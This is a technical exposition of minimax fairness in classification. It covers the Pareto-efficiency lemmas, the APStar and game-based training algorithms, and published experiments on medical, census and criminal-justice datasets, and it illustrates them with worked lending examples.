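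The exact version's tie-breaking rule can give unstable results in practice, however, because lenders always estimate risks from finite samples. In a case like one Diana and colleagues describe, one classifier has error rates of 50%, 50% and 0% in three groups, another has 51%, 0% and 50%, and the lender may choose between them at random. The rule selects only the first, since any use of the second raises the worst-group risk. But if the lender overestimates the lowest possible worst-group risk by half a point, it can use each classifier half the time. The error rates then become 50.5%, 25% and 25%, so a small estimation error has raised the third group's rate from 0% to 25%. Diana and colleagues therefore developed an approximate definition that tolerates such errors.

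### Two lemmas about equal risk

Martinez and colleagues prove (Lemma 3.1) that an efficient classifier with the same risk in every group is the minimax classifier. Suppose its risk is c in every group and another classifier had a worst-group risk below c. The other classifier's risk would then be below c in every group, so it would dominate the first, which contradicts the first one's efficiency. Park, Vlaski and Hanzo (2025) use the same argument in *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* to show that weak efficiency is enough.

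The lemma gives no help when the front contains no classifier with equal risks, as in the table. Lemma 3.2 covers that situation. Let m be the worst-group risk of the minimax Pareto fair classifier h\*, and let c be the common risk of any available classifier that has equal risks. For every group a,

c ≥ m ≥ R(h\*, a)

The left-hand inequality holds because an equal-risk classifier's worst-group risk is c, and no available classifier has a worst-group risk below m. The right-hand inequality holds because m is the largest of h\*'s group risks. So a lender that requires equal risks cannot make any group better off than under h\*, and may make every group worse off.

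The middle term describes a classifier that the lender can construct by starting from h\* and deliberately making more mistakes about the better-served groups until their risks rise to m. To turn L into M, the lender could toss a coin to decide about 151 of the 800 applications from group A. It would be wrong about half of these instead of 13%, which adds 56 mistakes. Diana and colleagues say that this procedure "makes plain the deficiencies of equal error solutions", because it is the best available way to reach equality and its second step, adding mistakes, only does harm. Martinez and colleagues are more neutral, leaving the choice to policymakers and recommending h\* as the starting point even for those who want equality.

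The lemma extends to approximate equality. If the lender allows a gap of up to g points between the highest and lowest group risk, the highest is still at least m, so every group's risk is at least m − g. With m at 20% and a gap of up to 3 points, group A's error rate would have to be at least 17%, compared with 13% under L.

Both lemmas compare classifiers from the same set, so they do not show that equal risk is always wasteful. A lender that collects better information about group B may be able to lower that group's risk to group A's level. Martinez and colleagues make the same point about improving the input features.

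### The smallest gap and the smallest worst risk

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2019) proposed the original version of the idea in *Fairness With Minimal Harm*. They were also concerned about unnecessary harm in health care, but they chose the efficient classifier with the smallest gap between group risks. The 2020 definition minimizes the worst group risk instead.

For two groups, the change usually makes no difference. Group A's risk rises and group B's falls along an unbroken front from the classifier that is best for group A to the one that is best for group B. If the two risks are equal at some point, that point minimizes the gap and, by Lemma 3.1, the worst-group risk. If group B's risk is always higher, every step along the front that lowers it also narrows the gap, so both rules select the classifier that is best for group B.

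Martinez and colleagues state that, for two groups, choosing the efficient classifier with the smallest gap in risk is the same as choosing the one with the smallest worst-group risk. This is not always true if the Pareto front has breaks in it. Suppose only two classifiers are available, both efficient. The first has error rates of 40% for group A and 30% for group B, and the second has 25% for group A and 38% for group B. The first has the smaller gap, 10 points against 13, but the second has the smaller worst-group risk, 38% against 40%.

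With three groups the rules can disagree even on an unbroken front:

| | Error in A | Error in B | Error in C | Gap (points) | Worst-group risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller worst risk | 10% | 25% | 30% | 20 | 30% |
| Smaller gap | 20% | 20% | 33% | 13 | 33% |

Both classifiers are efficient, because group B does better under the one with the smaller gap and the other two groups do better under the other. Choosing the smaller gap would double group A's error rate and add 3 points to the error rate of group C, which was already the worst served. If the lender mixed the two classifiers at random, each increase in the share of the smaller-gap classifier would narrow the gap but raise the worst-group risk, so no mixture satisfies both rules. The efficiency requirement does not rule out the smaller-gap classifier, because group B's gain makes the harm to the others "necessary" in the technical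 sense. Martinez and colleagues give this as their reason for preferring to minimize the worst-group risk.

### Reaching the front with weights

To find the minimax classifier, a lender needs some way of searching the front. Martinez and colleagues do this by giving each group a positive weight w, with the weights adding up to one, and minimising

w(A) × R(h, A) + w(B) × R(h, B)

The result is efficient for any choice of weights, because a classifier that dominated it would have a lower weighted sum. Ordinary training is the special case in which each group's weight is its share of the data.

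Conversely, their Theorem 4.1 shows that if the risks and the set of available classifiers are both convex, every efficient classifier minimises the weighted sum for some choice of weights. The set is convex if averaging the predictions of any two available classifiers gives another available classifier. A risk is convex if the averaged classifier's risk is never higher than the average of the two original risks. Under these conditions, ordinary training with the right weights on the groups produces the minimax classifier. Martinez and colleagues use an algorithm called APStar to search for those weights.

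Adding a fifth classifier, with an error rate of 19% in both groups, to the four in the first table shows why convexity matters. The fifth is efficient and has the lowest worst-group risk of the five, but no weights select it. Its weighted sum is always 19%, while L has a lower sum whenever group A's weight is above 1/7 and N has a lower sum whenever that weight is below 1/4. If the lender may pick a classifier at random for each applicant, it can achieve a lower worst-group risk than any of the five does alone. Using L with probability 8/15 and N with probability 7/15 gives an expected error rate of 18.6% in both groups. L and N tie for the lowest sum when group A's weight is 0.2. Randomising makes the front convex, which is why Diana and colleagues allow randomised classifiers from the start.

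Whether real models meet the conditions is less clear. The Brier score and cross-entropy, a loss based on the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, are both convex in the predicted probability. For neural networks, Martinez and colleagues rely on a theorem that large enough networks can approximate any function, including the average of two other networks. Linear logistic regression does not form a convex set in their sense, because the average of two logistic curves is generally not a logistic curve. Han and colleagues cover this case with a theorem that instead requires the loss to be convex in the model's parameters, as it is for logistic regression with cross-entropy.

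Weighted sums are less reliable for small networks. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) studied only two-layer linear networks that learn several tasks at once through a shared layer, with a separate output for each task. They measured squared error. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its own best result at the same time, and the front is a single point. If the layer is narrower, improving one task can worsen another. The achievable results then lie on several curved surfaces, and there can be efficient solutions that no weighted sum reaches where these surfaces meet in a valley. In their three-task example, weighted sums miss the balanced solution.

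Hu and colleagues study tasks rather than groups of people, but the geometry of the Pareto front is the same, and a minimax search usually targets balanced solutions. They propose randomisation as a remedy. Martinez and colleagues accept that without convexity their method may miss the minimax classifier, although the classifier it finds will still be Pareto efficient.

### Noise, and the cost of sharing one model

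Theorem 4.2 gives a formula for the classifier that minimises the weighted sum, assuming unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. It holds for both the Brier score and cross-entropy. For an applicant with features x, the best prediction is

h(x) = [w(A) p(x | A) p(repay | x, A) + w(B) p(x | B) p(repay | x, B)] / [w(A) p(x | A) + w(B) p(x | B)]

Here p(x | A) is how common the features x are in group A, and p(repay | x, A) is the chance that someone in group A with those features repays. The prediction is an average of the two groups' true chances, in which a group counts for more if it has a larger weight or if a larger share of its members has those features. When the weights are the groups' shares of the population, the formula gives the repayment rate among everyone with features x, which is the target of ordinary training.

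The proof is separate for each set of features x. The weighted loss for people with features x equals, up to a constant, the loss on a single population that mixes the two groups in the proportions given by the formula. For both losses, the best prediction for a single population is its true repayment rate.

Each group's risk then splits into two parts. For the Brier score,

R(h, a) = average of p(1 − p) + average of (p − h(x))²

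where p stands for p(repay | x, a) and both averages are over the members of group a. (Martinez and colleagues add up the squared differences for both outcomes, which doubles every figure.) The first part is noise. It remains even if the lender knows the group's exact repayment chances, because it cannot know which individuals will repay. The second part is the cost of sharing one model with people whose chances are different. For cross-entropy the formula has the same structure. Its noise term is the entropy of the outcome, a measure of the uncertainty left once the features and the group are known, and its sharing term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones.

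Suppose all applicants have identical credit files and the lender cannot see their groups, so it has to give everyone the same prediction. In group A, 90% of applicants would repay, and in group B, 60% would. The noise is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in group A and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in group B.

| Prediction for everyone | Weight on A | Brier risk in A | Brier risk in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% (ordinary training) | 0.8 | 0.094 | 0.298 |
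| 75% (equal weights) | 0.5 | 0.113 | 0.263 |
| 60% (minimax) | 0 | 0.180 | 0.240 |
| 50% (equal risk) | not efficient | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Group B's risk cannot fall below its noise of 0.24, and the minimax prediction achieves that minimum. Giving the groups equal weight leaves group B's risk above it. The groups have equal risk only if the lender predicts 50% for everyone, which is worse for both groups than the minimax prediction. This is consistent with Lemma 3.2.

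The minimax prediction of 60% requires a weight of exactly zero on group A, but Theorem 4.1 requires positive weights. With positive weights, the prediction can get arbitrarily close to 60% but cannot reach it. The endpoints of a Pareto front can be exceptions like this, so the theorem is slightly too strong as stated. A zero weight would also be risky for a lender with varied applicants, because training would then ignore any credit file that occurs only in group A.

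Under this definition, even a large harm to one group can count as necessary. In the same example, moving from ordinary training to the minimax prediction nearly doubles group A's risk. The last part of the move, from 63% to 60%, is the least favourable. It lowers group B's risk by 0.0009 and raises group A's by 0.0171, which is 19 times as much. Martinez and colleagues mention that some users may care about this ratio of harm to benefit, and suggest limiting the ratio between the weights. Diana and colleagues instead let the lender set a ceiling slightly above the lowest possible worst-group risk, then minimise overall loss while keeping every group's risk under that ceiling. Both approaches give up strict minimax fairness to avoid large losses for one group that bring only tiny gains for another.

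Changing the weights affects only the sharing cost, so the groups' interests stop conflicting when that cost disappears. Martinez and colleagues identify two such cases in Lemma 4.3:

- The features contain everything about the outcome that group membership would reveal. People with the same file then have the same chance of repaying in either group, and one prediction suits both.
- The features reveal the group. The model can then give each group its own predictions. In the example it would predict 90% for group A and 60% for group B, and the risks would be 0.09 and 0.24.

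In both cases the Pareto front is a single point, where every group has the lowest risk possible with those features. The risks may still be unequal, because the noise can differ between groups. Closing the remaining gap would require either better features or worse predictions for one group.

*When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?* (Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2023) shows that ordinary training produces a minimax classifier in these cases if the model is flexible enough. Ordinary training minimizes the overall loss. If the model can identify each applicant's group, it can improve its predictions for group B without changing those for group A, so the overall loss is lowest only when the predictions for each group are as good as possible. If the model can pick out only 70% of group B without including anyone from group A, ordinary training still gives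 those people predictions as good as those of a model built for group B alone.

Minimax training therefore matters most in two cases. One is when group membership would add information about the outcome that the features lack, and the group can't be inferred from the features. The other is when the model is too simple to treat the groups differently.

### Why the labels have to be trustworthy

In both their introduction and their discussion, Martinez and colleagues limit their proposal to problems in which the training labels are "trustworthy (not affected by discrimination)". Their lemmas and theorems hold whether or not the labels are trustworthy, but every risk in them measures disagreement with the labels. An efficient classifier is therefore one whose agreement with the labels cannot improve for one group without getting worse for another. If the labels are wrong, we can infer little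 from this efficiency about harm to the people concerned.

In the example with identical credit files, suppose the records list a third of group B's repayers as defaulters. Group B's recorded repayment rate would be 40% instead of 60%, and the minimax prediction computed from the records would be 50% for everyone. Measured against actual repayment, that prediction is worse for both groups than a prediction of 60%.

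The assumption that data are "not affected by discrimination" could also exclude accurate records of an unjust situation, such as a lower base rate that results from generations of low wages. The calculations would work as intended on such records, and the minimax classifier would predict the results of that discrimination as well as it could for the worst-served group. Singh and colleagues state the stronger version of the assumption as a limitation of their work, saying that the training data must represent "the world as it should be".

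### Equal risk is not equal selection

Lemma 3.2 gives a reason not to require equal risk, whereas demographic parity requires equal selection rates. Either can hold without the other. In the example with identical credit files, a lender that approves anyone with a better than even chance of repaying would approve every applicant under ordinary training, equal weights or the minimax prediction, so parity holds in all three cases even though the group risks differ. The lender in the previous section that could predict repayment perfectly had zero risk for each group, but its selection rates were 30 percentage points apart.

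The proof of the lemma does not apply to parity either. It relies on an equal-risk classifier giving every group the same risk as its worst-served group. A classifier with equal selection rates may give one group a much lower risk than the other, and a lower risk than the minimax classifier would give it. Suppose K, in the first table, approves 70% of each group. K then satisfies parity, while L, with selection rates of 69% and 40%, does not. K is also efficient. Replacing it with L would cut group B's error rate from 26% to 20% but raise group A's from 10% to 13%, so K does not count as a case of unnecessary harm under the framework.

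The definition rejects K only because K's worst-group risk is higher, and whether that benefits group B depends on the mistakes involved. With the base rates of the first lending table, K would refuse 6 of the 100 people in group B who would repay, compared with 30 for L, but it would lend to 46 of the 100 who would default, compared with 10 for L. Martinez and colleagues leave such cases open. They write that demographic parity and similar criteria can be appropriate in many settings, and recommend their own definition for fields such as health care, where prediction quality matters most.

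## Training a minimax classifier, and what the experiments found

Once a lender has the right group weights, ordinary training software can usually find the minimax classifier. But the right weights depend on how well the available classifiers can predict each group, so the lender can't know them in advance. It has to train with some weights, measure the group risks, adjust the weights and train again. Researchers have proposed several ways to adjust the weights, and have tested whether the resulting classifiers serve the worst-off group better than ordinarily trained ones.

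### APStar

APStar, the algorithm that Martinez and colleagues use to search for the weights, starts by training with equal weights on all groups. Its first target is the worst-group risk of that classifier. It then repeats four steps:

1. Mark every group whose risk is at or above the target.
2. Shift weight towards the marked groups.
3. Retrain with the new weights and measure the group risks again.
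4. If the worst-group risk is a new low, save the classifier and make that risk the new target.

With the setting that Martinez and colleagues used in their experiments, the rule for shifting weight is

new weights = (K × old weights + u) / (K + 1)

Here u divides a total weight of 1 equally among the marked groups and gives the other groups zero weight. K starts at 1 and rises by one each round, so the weights move halfway to u in the first round, a third of the way in the second and a quarter in the third. After each new low, the algorithm cuts K back to a preset limit if K has passed it, so that later steps do not become too small.

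Suppose again that all applicants have identical credit files, but that 90% of group A and 30% of group B would repay. The lender has to give everyone the same prediction, and for any weights on the two groups, the best prediction is the weighted average of 90% and 30%. With the Brier score, the noise is 0.09 in group A and 0.21 in group B, and each group's risk is its noise plus the squared distance between the prediction and the group's repayment rate.

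| Round | Weight on A | Prediction | Risk in A | Risk in B | Target | Marked next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 60% | 0.180 | 0.300 | 0.300 | B |
| 1 | 0.250 | 45% | 0.293 | 0.233 | 0.293 | A |
| 2 | 0.500 | 60% | 0.180 | 0.300 | 0.293 | B |
| 3 | 0.375 | 52.5% | 0.231 | 0.261 | 0.261 | B |

The first step goes too far and makes group A the worst-served group. The second step returns to the starting weights. K has grown by then, so the third step is smaller than the first and lowers the worst-group risk to 0.261. After six rounds, the risk is 0.256. The lowest possible value is 0.25, which occurs when the prediction is 50% and group A has a weight of one third.

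Shifting weight to a single group never raises that group's risk, and the method relies on this. If group B's risk is below the target, it stays below as the lender moves from the current weights towards putting all the weight on B. The weights that keep B's risk below the target therefore form a star-shaped set, which is where APStar gets its name. Weights that bring every group's risk below the target must lie where all the groups' sets overlap, and APStar searches for this overlap by stepping towards the groups that are still above the target.

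Martinez and colleagues did not prove that their search algorithm, APStar, always succeeds. Its steps shrink slowly enough for the weights to reach any point, but the weights could in principle cycle. On randomly generated test problems with three groups, APStar always found weights that beat the target, and on average it needed far fewer rounds than random search.

Every round requires a full training run, and Martinez and colleagues allowed at most 20. They also tried a version that trains only once. It estimates the outcome probabilities separately for each group, estimates how likely a person with given features is to belong to each group, and combines these estimates using the formula from Theorem 4.2. Changing the weights then takes only arithmetic, so they could allow 500 rounds. But the outcome estimates for a small group no longer draw on examples from larger groups. In simulations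 where the features predicted the outcome in the same way for every group, the first version, which uses a single model for all groups, did better, especially when data were scarce.

Both versions measure the group risks on validation data because a large network's training risks can be too close to zero to show which groups to mark.

### A game between a learner and a regulator

Diana and colleagues use a different rule for the weights, and they proved that it works. They describe training as a game between two players. In each round a regulator sets the group weights, and a learner responds with the classifier that has the lowest weighted risk. The regulator then multiplies each group's weight by

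exp(η × the group's risk)

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the steps. The weights start at the groups' shares of the data, so the first classifier is the one that ordinary training would produce. If group A makes up 80% of the applicants in the example above, the first prediction is 78% and the risks are 0.10 in group A and 0.44 in group B. With η at 1, group B's share of the weight would rise from 20% to 26%. Unlike APStar, this rule takes account of how much the risks differ, and not only of which groups are above a target.

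The result is a lottery over all the classifiers trained along the way. For each applicant, the lender picks one of them at random. To get within ε of the lowest possible worst-group risk, the lender needs

T = ln(number of groups) / (2ε²)

rounds. For a tolerance of one percentage point, that is about 3,470 training runs with two groups and 10,400 with eight. Doubling the tolerance cuts the number to a quarter.

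The proof is short. Let v be the lowest possible worst-group risk.

1. The learner's weighted risk is at most v in every round. The minimax classifier has a risk of at most v in each group, so its weighted risk is at most v whatever the weights are, and the learner does at least as well.
2. The regulator's rule guarantees that the weighted risk, averaged over all rounds, is at most ε below the average risk of any single group.
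3. The average risk of the worst-served group is the worst-group risk of the lottery, which is therefore at most v + ε.

The first step assumes the learner finds the best classifier exactly. This is realistic for linear regression with squared error, but no efficient method does it for the 0/1 loss, so Diana and colleagues trained their classifiers on a smoother loss, such as cross-entropy. The guarantee covers only the smoother loss, and they call the algorithm a "principled heuristic" for error rates. In one test on bank marketing data, the trade-off between overall and worst-group performance looked similar under both losses.

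They also criticise APStar for relying on knowledge of the distributions behind the data, but the version that retrains a single model needs only the measured group risks.

A relaxed version of the game is for lenders that set a ceiling, γ, on the group risks, as described in the previous section. Each group's weight is its share of the data plus a penalty that starts at zero. After each round, the regulator adds η × (the group's risk − γ) to the penalty, but never lets it fall below zero. A group therefore gains weight when its risk is above the ceiling, and any extra weight shrinks when its risk is below it. Running the game with a series of ceilings shows how much overall accuracy the lender gives up for each improvement in the worst-group risk.

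The guarantee for the relaxed version is much weaker. With two groups and a tolerance of 10 points, the bound is 270,400 rounds, compared with 35 for the strict version. With a tolerance of one point, it is about 250 billion rounds. Anyone who uses the relaxed version is therefore relying on it to converge much sooner than the proof guarantees.

The relaxed version can also limit one type of error. Diana and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a dataset of arrest records from Broward County, Florida, by predicting whether a person would be rearrested within two years. A false positive could contribute to wrongful detention. When they minimised only the overall error, the highest false positive rate in any group was about 37%. Capping that rate at 5% gave an overall error of 39%, and capping it at zero gave 44%. A strict minimax rule would be pointless here, since a classifier that never predicts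 rearrest has no false positives.

Later solvers mainly reduce computation. Singh and colleagues describe methods that update the model after each example or small batch instead of retraining it every round, although it is unclear how to train decision trees with the methods that need gradients. The method of Park and colleagues needs less computation per step than earlier methods that search for an efficient solution with equal risks, and it works better with many groups than adjusting the model for whichever group is currently worst. But it requires that such a solution exist, and there is none in the previous section's example, with repayment rates of 90% and 60%. Park and colleagues tested the method only on artificial problems.

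### The 2020 experiments

Martinez and colleagues report their largest gains for data about people on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. They trained a neural network to predict whether a patient would die, using statistics on the 10,000 most frequent words in the clinical notes from the first 48 hours. They divided the patients into eight groups by age (under or over 55), ethnicity (white or nonwhite) and outcome (survived or died). The groups ranged in size from older white patients who survived, at 57% of the data, to younger nonwhite patients who died, at 0.4%.

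| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap between groups (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.5% | 19.0% | 80.5 |
| Balanced sampling | 79.4% | 66.8% | 22.6 |
| Three parity-type methods | 86.2% to 89.3% | 25.1% to 32.0% | 62.9 to 76.4 |
| APStar | 76.2% | 72.6% | 17.1 |
| APStar, then equalised | 72.4% | 72.0% | 11.4 |

Balanced sampling, which trains on equal numbers of examples from each group, raised worst-group accuracy by 48 points. APStar added another 6 points and lowered average accuracy by a further 3 points.

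For the last row, Martinez and colleagues applied a correction designed by Hardt and colleagues to make accuracy equal across age and ethnic groups. The gap narrowed and average accuracy fell by almost 4 points, but the worst-served group did not benefit. We would expect this result from Lemma 3.2.

The groups are defined partly by outcome, so each contains only patients who died or only patients who survived. Accuracy is the share of deaths that the model predicted in a group of patients who died, and the share of patients it correctly predicted would live in a group of survivors. The model from ordinary training predicted only 19% of the deaths among older nonwhite patients, but was right about nearly all survivors. APStar minimised the largest of eight error rates, four for missed deaths and four for false alarms. Most patients survived, so an average accuracy of 76.2% means that its model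 gave false alarms for roughly a quarter of the survivors.

The table is not a fair test of demographic parity. The three parity-type methods try to make predictions less dependent on group membership. One alters the input features until they have the same distribution in every group, and the other two add a penalty or a constraint during training. Martinez and colleagues applied these methods only to age and ethnicity, because making predictions independent of the outcome would make them useless for predicting it. But they judged the methods on groups defined by outcome as well as age and ethnicity. The low scores show that parity between ethnic or age groups does not stop a classifier from missing most deaths, which parity is not meant to do. The parity-type methods also used linear classifiers on features learned by the ordinary network, while APStar trained a whole network.

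Martinez and colleagues also used HAM10000, a collection of about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, with the seven diagnoses themselves as the groups. A classifier trained in the ordinary way recognised only 2.6% of the cases of the rarest diagnosis, a benign growth called dermatofibroma. With APStar, accuracy was at least 63.9% for every diagnosis. Accuracy on melanoma, a dangerous cancer, rose from 43.7% to 67.5%, but accuracy on ordinary moles, which made up two thirds of the photographs, fell from 93.7% to 64.1%. The minimax rule gives errors on moles and melanomas the same importance, though a dermatologist might weigh them differently.

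The results on the Adult census data are a fairer comparison with parity, because every method was meant to protect the same groups, men and women. The gains were very small. Ordinary logistic regression predicted income correctly for 80.5% of men and 92.3% of women, so men were the worst-served group. APStar raised the figure for men to 81.0% with logistic regression and to between 81.3% and 81.5% with neural networks. The parity-type methods scored between 80.7% and 80.9%. Most of these figures varied by about half a point between random splits of the data. Balanced sampling did not help, because it gives more weight to the smaller group, and men, the larger group, had the higher error rate.

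When Martinez and colleagues divided the same people into four groups by sex and ethnicity, ordinary logistic regression and the APStar version both had a worst-group accuracy of 80.6%. They also tested the methods on the German credit data, but with only 1,000 people, the results varied by several points between splits, which is too much to rank the methods.

### Minimax compared with equal error

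Diana and colleagues compared their minimax algorithm with an earlier one that makes error rates equal. They report two cases in which minimax was clearly better.

The first was a regression task, predicting how many public bicycles people in Seoul would rent in a given hour, with the four seasons as groups. Equalising the errors raised those for winter and autumn to the level of the worst season, whose error did not change. This shows levelling down on real data, although differences in error between seasons are not discrimination.

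The second was COMPAS, with groups defined by race and by sex. Under the minimax model, the groups' error rates ranged from about 29.5% to about 32.5%. Under the equal-error model, they were all between 38% and 39%, so every group's error rate was at least 5 percentage points higher than under the minimax model. Both models used the same kind of linear rule, and all these error rates were measured on the training data.

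Equalising errors doesn't have to raise error as much as the COMPAS result suggests. Anyone who can treat groups differently could equalise the errors at 32.5% by adding mistakes to the minimax model, as in the previous section, without harming the worst-served group. The additional errors came from the equal-error algorithm and the limits of linear rules.

Minimax solutions often come close to equal risk, at least among the worst-served groups. If one group alone had the highest risk, the lender could usually lower that group's risk slightly by accepting a little more for another group, and could keep doing so until a second group had the same risk as the first. In a test on predicting violent crime rates in American communities, the minimax model had nearly equal errors for three of the groups and a slightly lower error for mostly white communities.

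### When ordinary training is already minimax

Singh and colleagues noticed that minimax training rarely improved on ordinary training when the models were sophisticated. They proved that ordinary training gives every group the lowest risk available under two conditions:

- Recoverable groups: the model can work out from the features which group each person in the training data belongs to. This is automatic if group membership is one of the features.
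- An expressive class of models: if f, g and h are available models, then so is the model h(x) × f(x) + (1 − h(x)) × g(x). When h indicates membership of group B, this model uses f for group B and g for everyone else.

Such a model can improve its predictions for one group without changing them for another, so ordinary training produces a classifier that is minimax, Pareto-efficient and lexicographically fair.

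A decision tree can satisfy the second condition by splitting on group membership first and then growing a separate branch for each group. Random forests and large neural networks are flexible enough to do something similar. Logistic regression can add a fixed amount to the score of everyone in group B when group membership is an input, but it still has to give income the same weight in both groups. If income predicts repayment well in group A and badly in group B, that single weight has to be a compromise between the two.

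Singh and colleagues tested the theory on 36 combinations of a dataset and a way of dividing people into groups. Twenty-four came from the American Community Survey, a census survey, and involved tasks about income, employment and health insurance in four states. The others included COMPAS, German credit, credit card default, hospital records and bank marketing. The datasets ranged from 299 to almost 380,000 records. Every model received group membership as a feature, so the first condition held by design. The researchers compared ordinary training with the algorithm of Diana and colleagues and with separate models trained for each group.

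Singh and colleagues tested whether the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training was, on average, less than one percentage point below that of minimax training. On held-out data, all five types of model passed, including logistic regression. When the test used cross-entropy instead of accuracy, random forests and neural networks still passed, but logistic regression and decision trees with up to eight levels did not. On the training data, trees with only two levels also failed the accuracy test, while those with four or eight levels passed.

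These results support a weaker statement than the one in the theorem. No type of model passed the stricter test, which required ordinary and minimax training to have the same worst-group accuracy on held-out data, to within a point. One reason may be that the minimax algorithm sometimes performed badly. Its guarantee does not cover neural networks, and some of the minimax networks had unusually low worst-group accuracy even on the training data.

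The comparison with separate models avoids this problem because it doesn't involve a game. On the training data, to which the theorem applies, random forests and neural networks trained in the ordinary way matched the worst-group accuracy of separate models to within a point. But the tests concern averages over 36 cases, two thirds of them from one survey, so minimax training could still help noticeably on a particular dataset.

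Singh and colleagues then removed group membership from the features and repeated the experiment on most of the datasets. Ordinary training again passed the one-point test on held-out data for both random forests and neural networks, probably because the other features contained enough information about each person's group.

Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) describe the same pattern in *OxonFair*, which presents an open-source toolkit for adjusting a trained classifier's decision thresholds to meet a fairness goal. They state that boosted trees, random forests and deep networks already tend to be optimal for each group, so minimax methods give results "indistinguishable" from those of ordinary training. They make an exception for groups defined partly by the outcome.

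A lender with a flexible model and accurate data should therefore try ordinary training first. Minimax training is more useful to a lender that needs a simple model, perhaps because it has to explain its decisions to applicants. Diana and colleagues used linear models for most of their experiments and found clear trade-offs between groups, even though the models included each person's group as an input.

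### Groups that include the outcome

The theorem doesn't apply when groups are defined partly by the outcome, because the outcome can't be determined from the features. If it could, the classifier would make no mistakes. This explains why APStar made a large difference on MIMIC-III and HAM10000 but little on the Adult data.

Even then, the lender may not need to retrain anything. Martinez and colleagues show that when the groups are the possible outcomes, every efficient classifier is a reweighted version of the ordinary one. The lender divides each outcome's weight by how common the outcome is, multiplies the result by the ordinary model's probability for that outcome, and rescales the products to add up to one. For a yes-or-no prediction, this means moving the decision threshold. For example, if 10% of patients die and the two outcomes have equal weight, the rule predicts death for every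 patient whose estimated risk of dying is above 10%, instead of 50%.

Much of the improvement on MIMIC-III may therefore have come from a lower threshold. The ordinary classifier predicted death only when its estimated probability of death was above 50%, and few patients reach that level, even among those who die. Its 19% accuracy in the worst group therefore does not show that it was bad at identifying the patients at greatest risk. An ordinary classifier with a lower threshold would have been a useful comparison, but Martinez and colleagues did not include one. Delaney and colleagues take this simpler approach of adjusting thresholds in their toolkit. It measures accuracy separately for positive and negative cases in each group, then uses validation data to choose the thresholds that make the lowest of these accuracies as high as possible.

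Including the outcome also changes what the minimax rule asks of a lender. In the first lending table, the error rates were 13% for group A and 20% for group B. If the lender also divides applicants by whether they would repay, there are four groups:

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% wrongly refused | 20% wrongly approved |
| Group B | 30% wrongly refused | 10% wrongly approved |

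The worst-served group is now the people in group B who would repay, and the lender can serve them better only by approving more of them. This will raise group B's selection rate above 40%, closer to group A's 69%, unless the lender refuses enough other applicants from group B to offset it. If the lender looks only at each group's overall error rate, it could instead reduce group B's errors by refusing more of the applicants who would default, which would widen the gap in selection rates. How far minimax fairness conflicts with demographic parity therefore depends partly on how the lender defines the groups.

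## When one group is harder to predict than another

The minimax rule favours whichever group has the highest risk, whatever the reason. One possible reason is noise. Applicants with the same credit file may behave differently, and this may happen more often in one group than in another. A noisy group can have the highest risk under every classifier available to the lender, even if the data are accurate. The minimax rule may then impose large losses on other groups for a tiny gain to the noisy one.

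### A small gain for one group and a large loss for another

Suppose that group B is the noisier group and that the lender has only two classifiers to choose from:

| | Risk in B | Risk in A | Mistakes about 200 people in B | Mistakes about 800 people in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 60 | 40 |
| Classifier 2 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 58 | 200 |

Both classifiers are efficient because each is better for one of the groups. The minimax rule selects classifier 2 because its worst-group error rate is 0.29, compared with 0.30 for classifier 1. With classifier 2, the lender makes two fewer mistakes about group B and 160 more about group A.

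*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a similar example using squared error. In one population the outcome is always 0.1, and in the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The only available predictions are 0.3 and 0.6. Predicting 0.3 gives a risk of 0.04 in the first population and 0.29 in the second, while predicting 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.26. The minimax rule chooses 0.6 because its higher risk is smaller, although 0.3 is within 0.2 of both populations' averages and 0.6 is 0.5 away from the first. Noise adds 0.25 to the second population's risk under either prediction, and without it the rule would choose 0.3.

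A lemma in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) helps show when noise has this effect. It applies to linear models with squared error, where each group's risk is its noise plus the extra error from sharing a model. Suppose the lender uses group B's best model for everyone. If group B's noise exceeds group A's by more than the extra error this causes group A, group B still has the higher risk. The minimax rule then chooses group B's best model and gives no weight to group A's errors. This happened in the earlier example with identical credit files, where the noise differed by 0.15 and predicting 60% for everyone raised group A's error by only 0.09.

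### Regret, improvement and relative improvement

Researchers have proposed three replacements for raw risk. Let best(a) be the lowest risk that any available classifier achieves for group a, and let baseline(a) be the group's risk under a simple rule, such as approving everyone.

- Minimax regret makes the largest value of R(h, a) − best(a) as small as possible.
- Maximin improvement makes the smallest value of baseline(a) − R(h, a) as large as possible.
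- Maximin relative improvement makes the smallest value of [baseline(a) − R(h, a)] / [baseline(a) − best(a)] as large as possible.

Agarwal and Zhang proposed minimax regret for this setting, and Han and colleagues proposed relative improvement. In the example above, classifier 1's worst regret is 0.01 and classifier 2's is 0.20. If approving everyone has a risk of 0.40 in group B and 0.30 in group A, classifier 1 is the better choice under all three replacements.

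They disagree when the trade-off is more gradual. With the same baseline, suppose the lender can choose among five other classifiers:

| Classifier | Risk in B | Risk in A | Worst regret | Smallest improvement | Smallest relative improvement | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 17% | ordinary training |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 58% | minimax regret |
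| 5 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 71% | relative improvement |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 50% | improvement |
| 7 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 17% | minimax risk |

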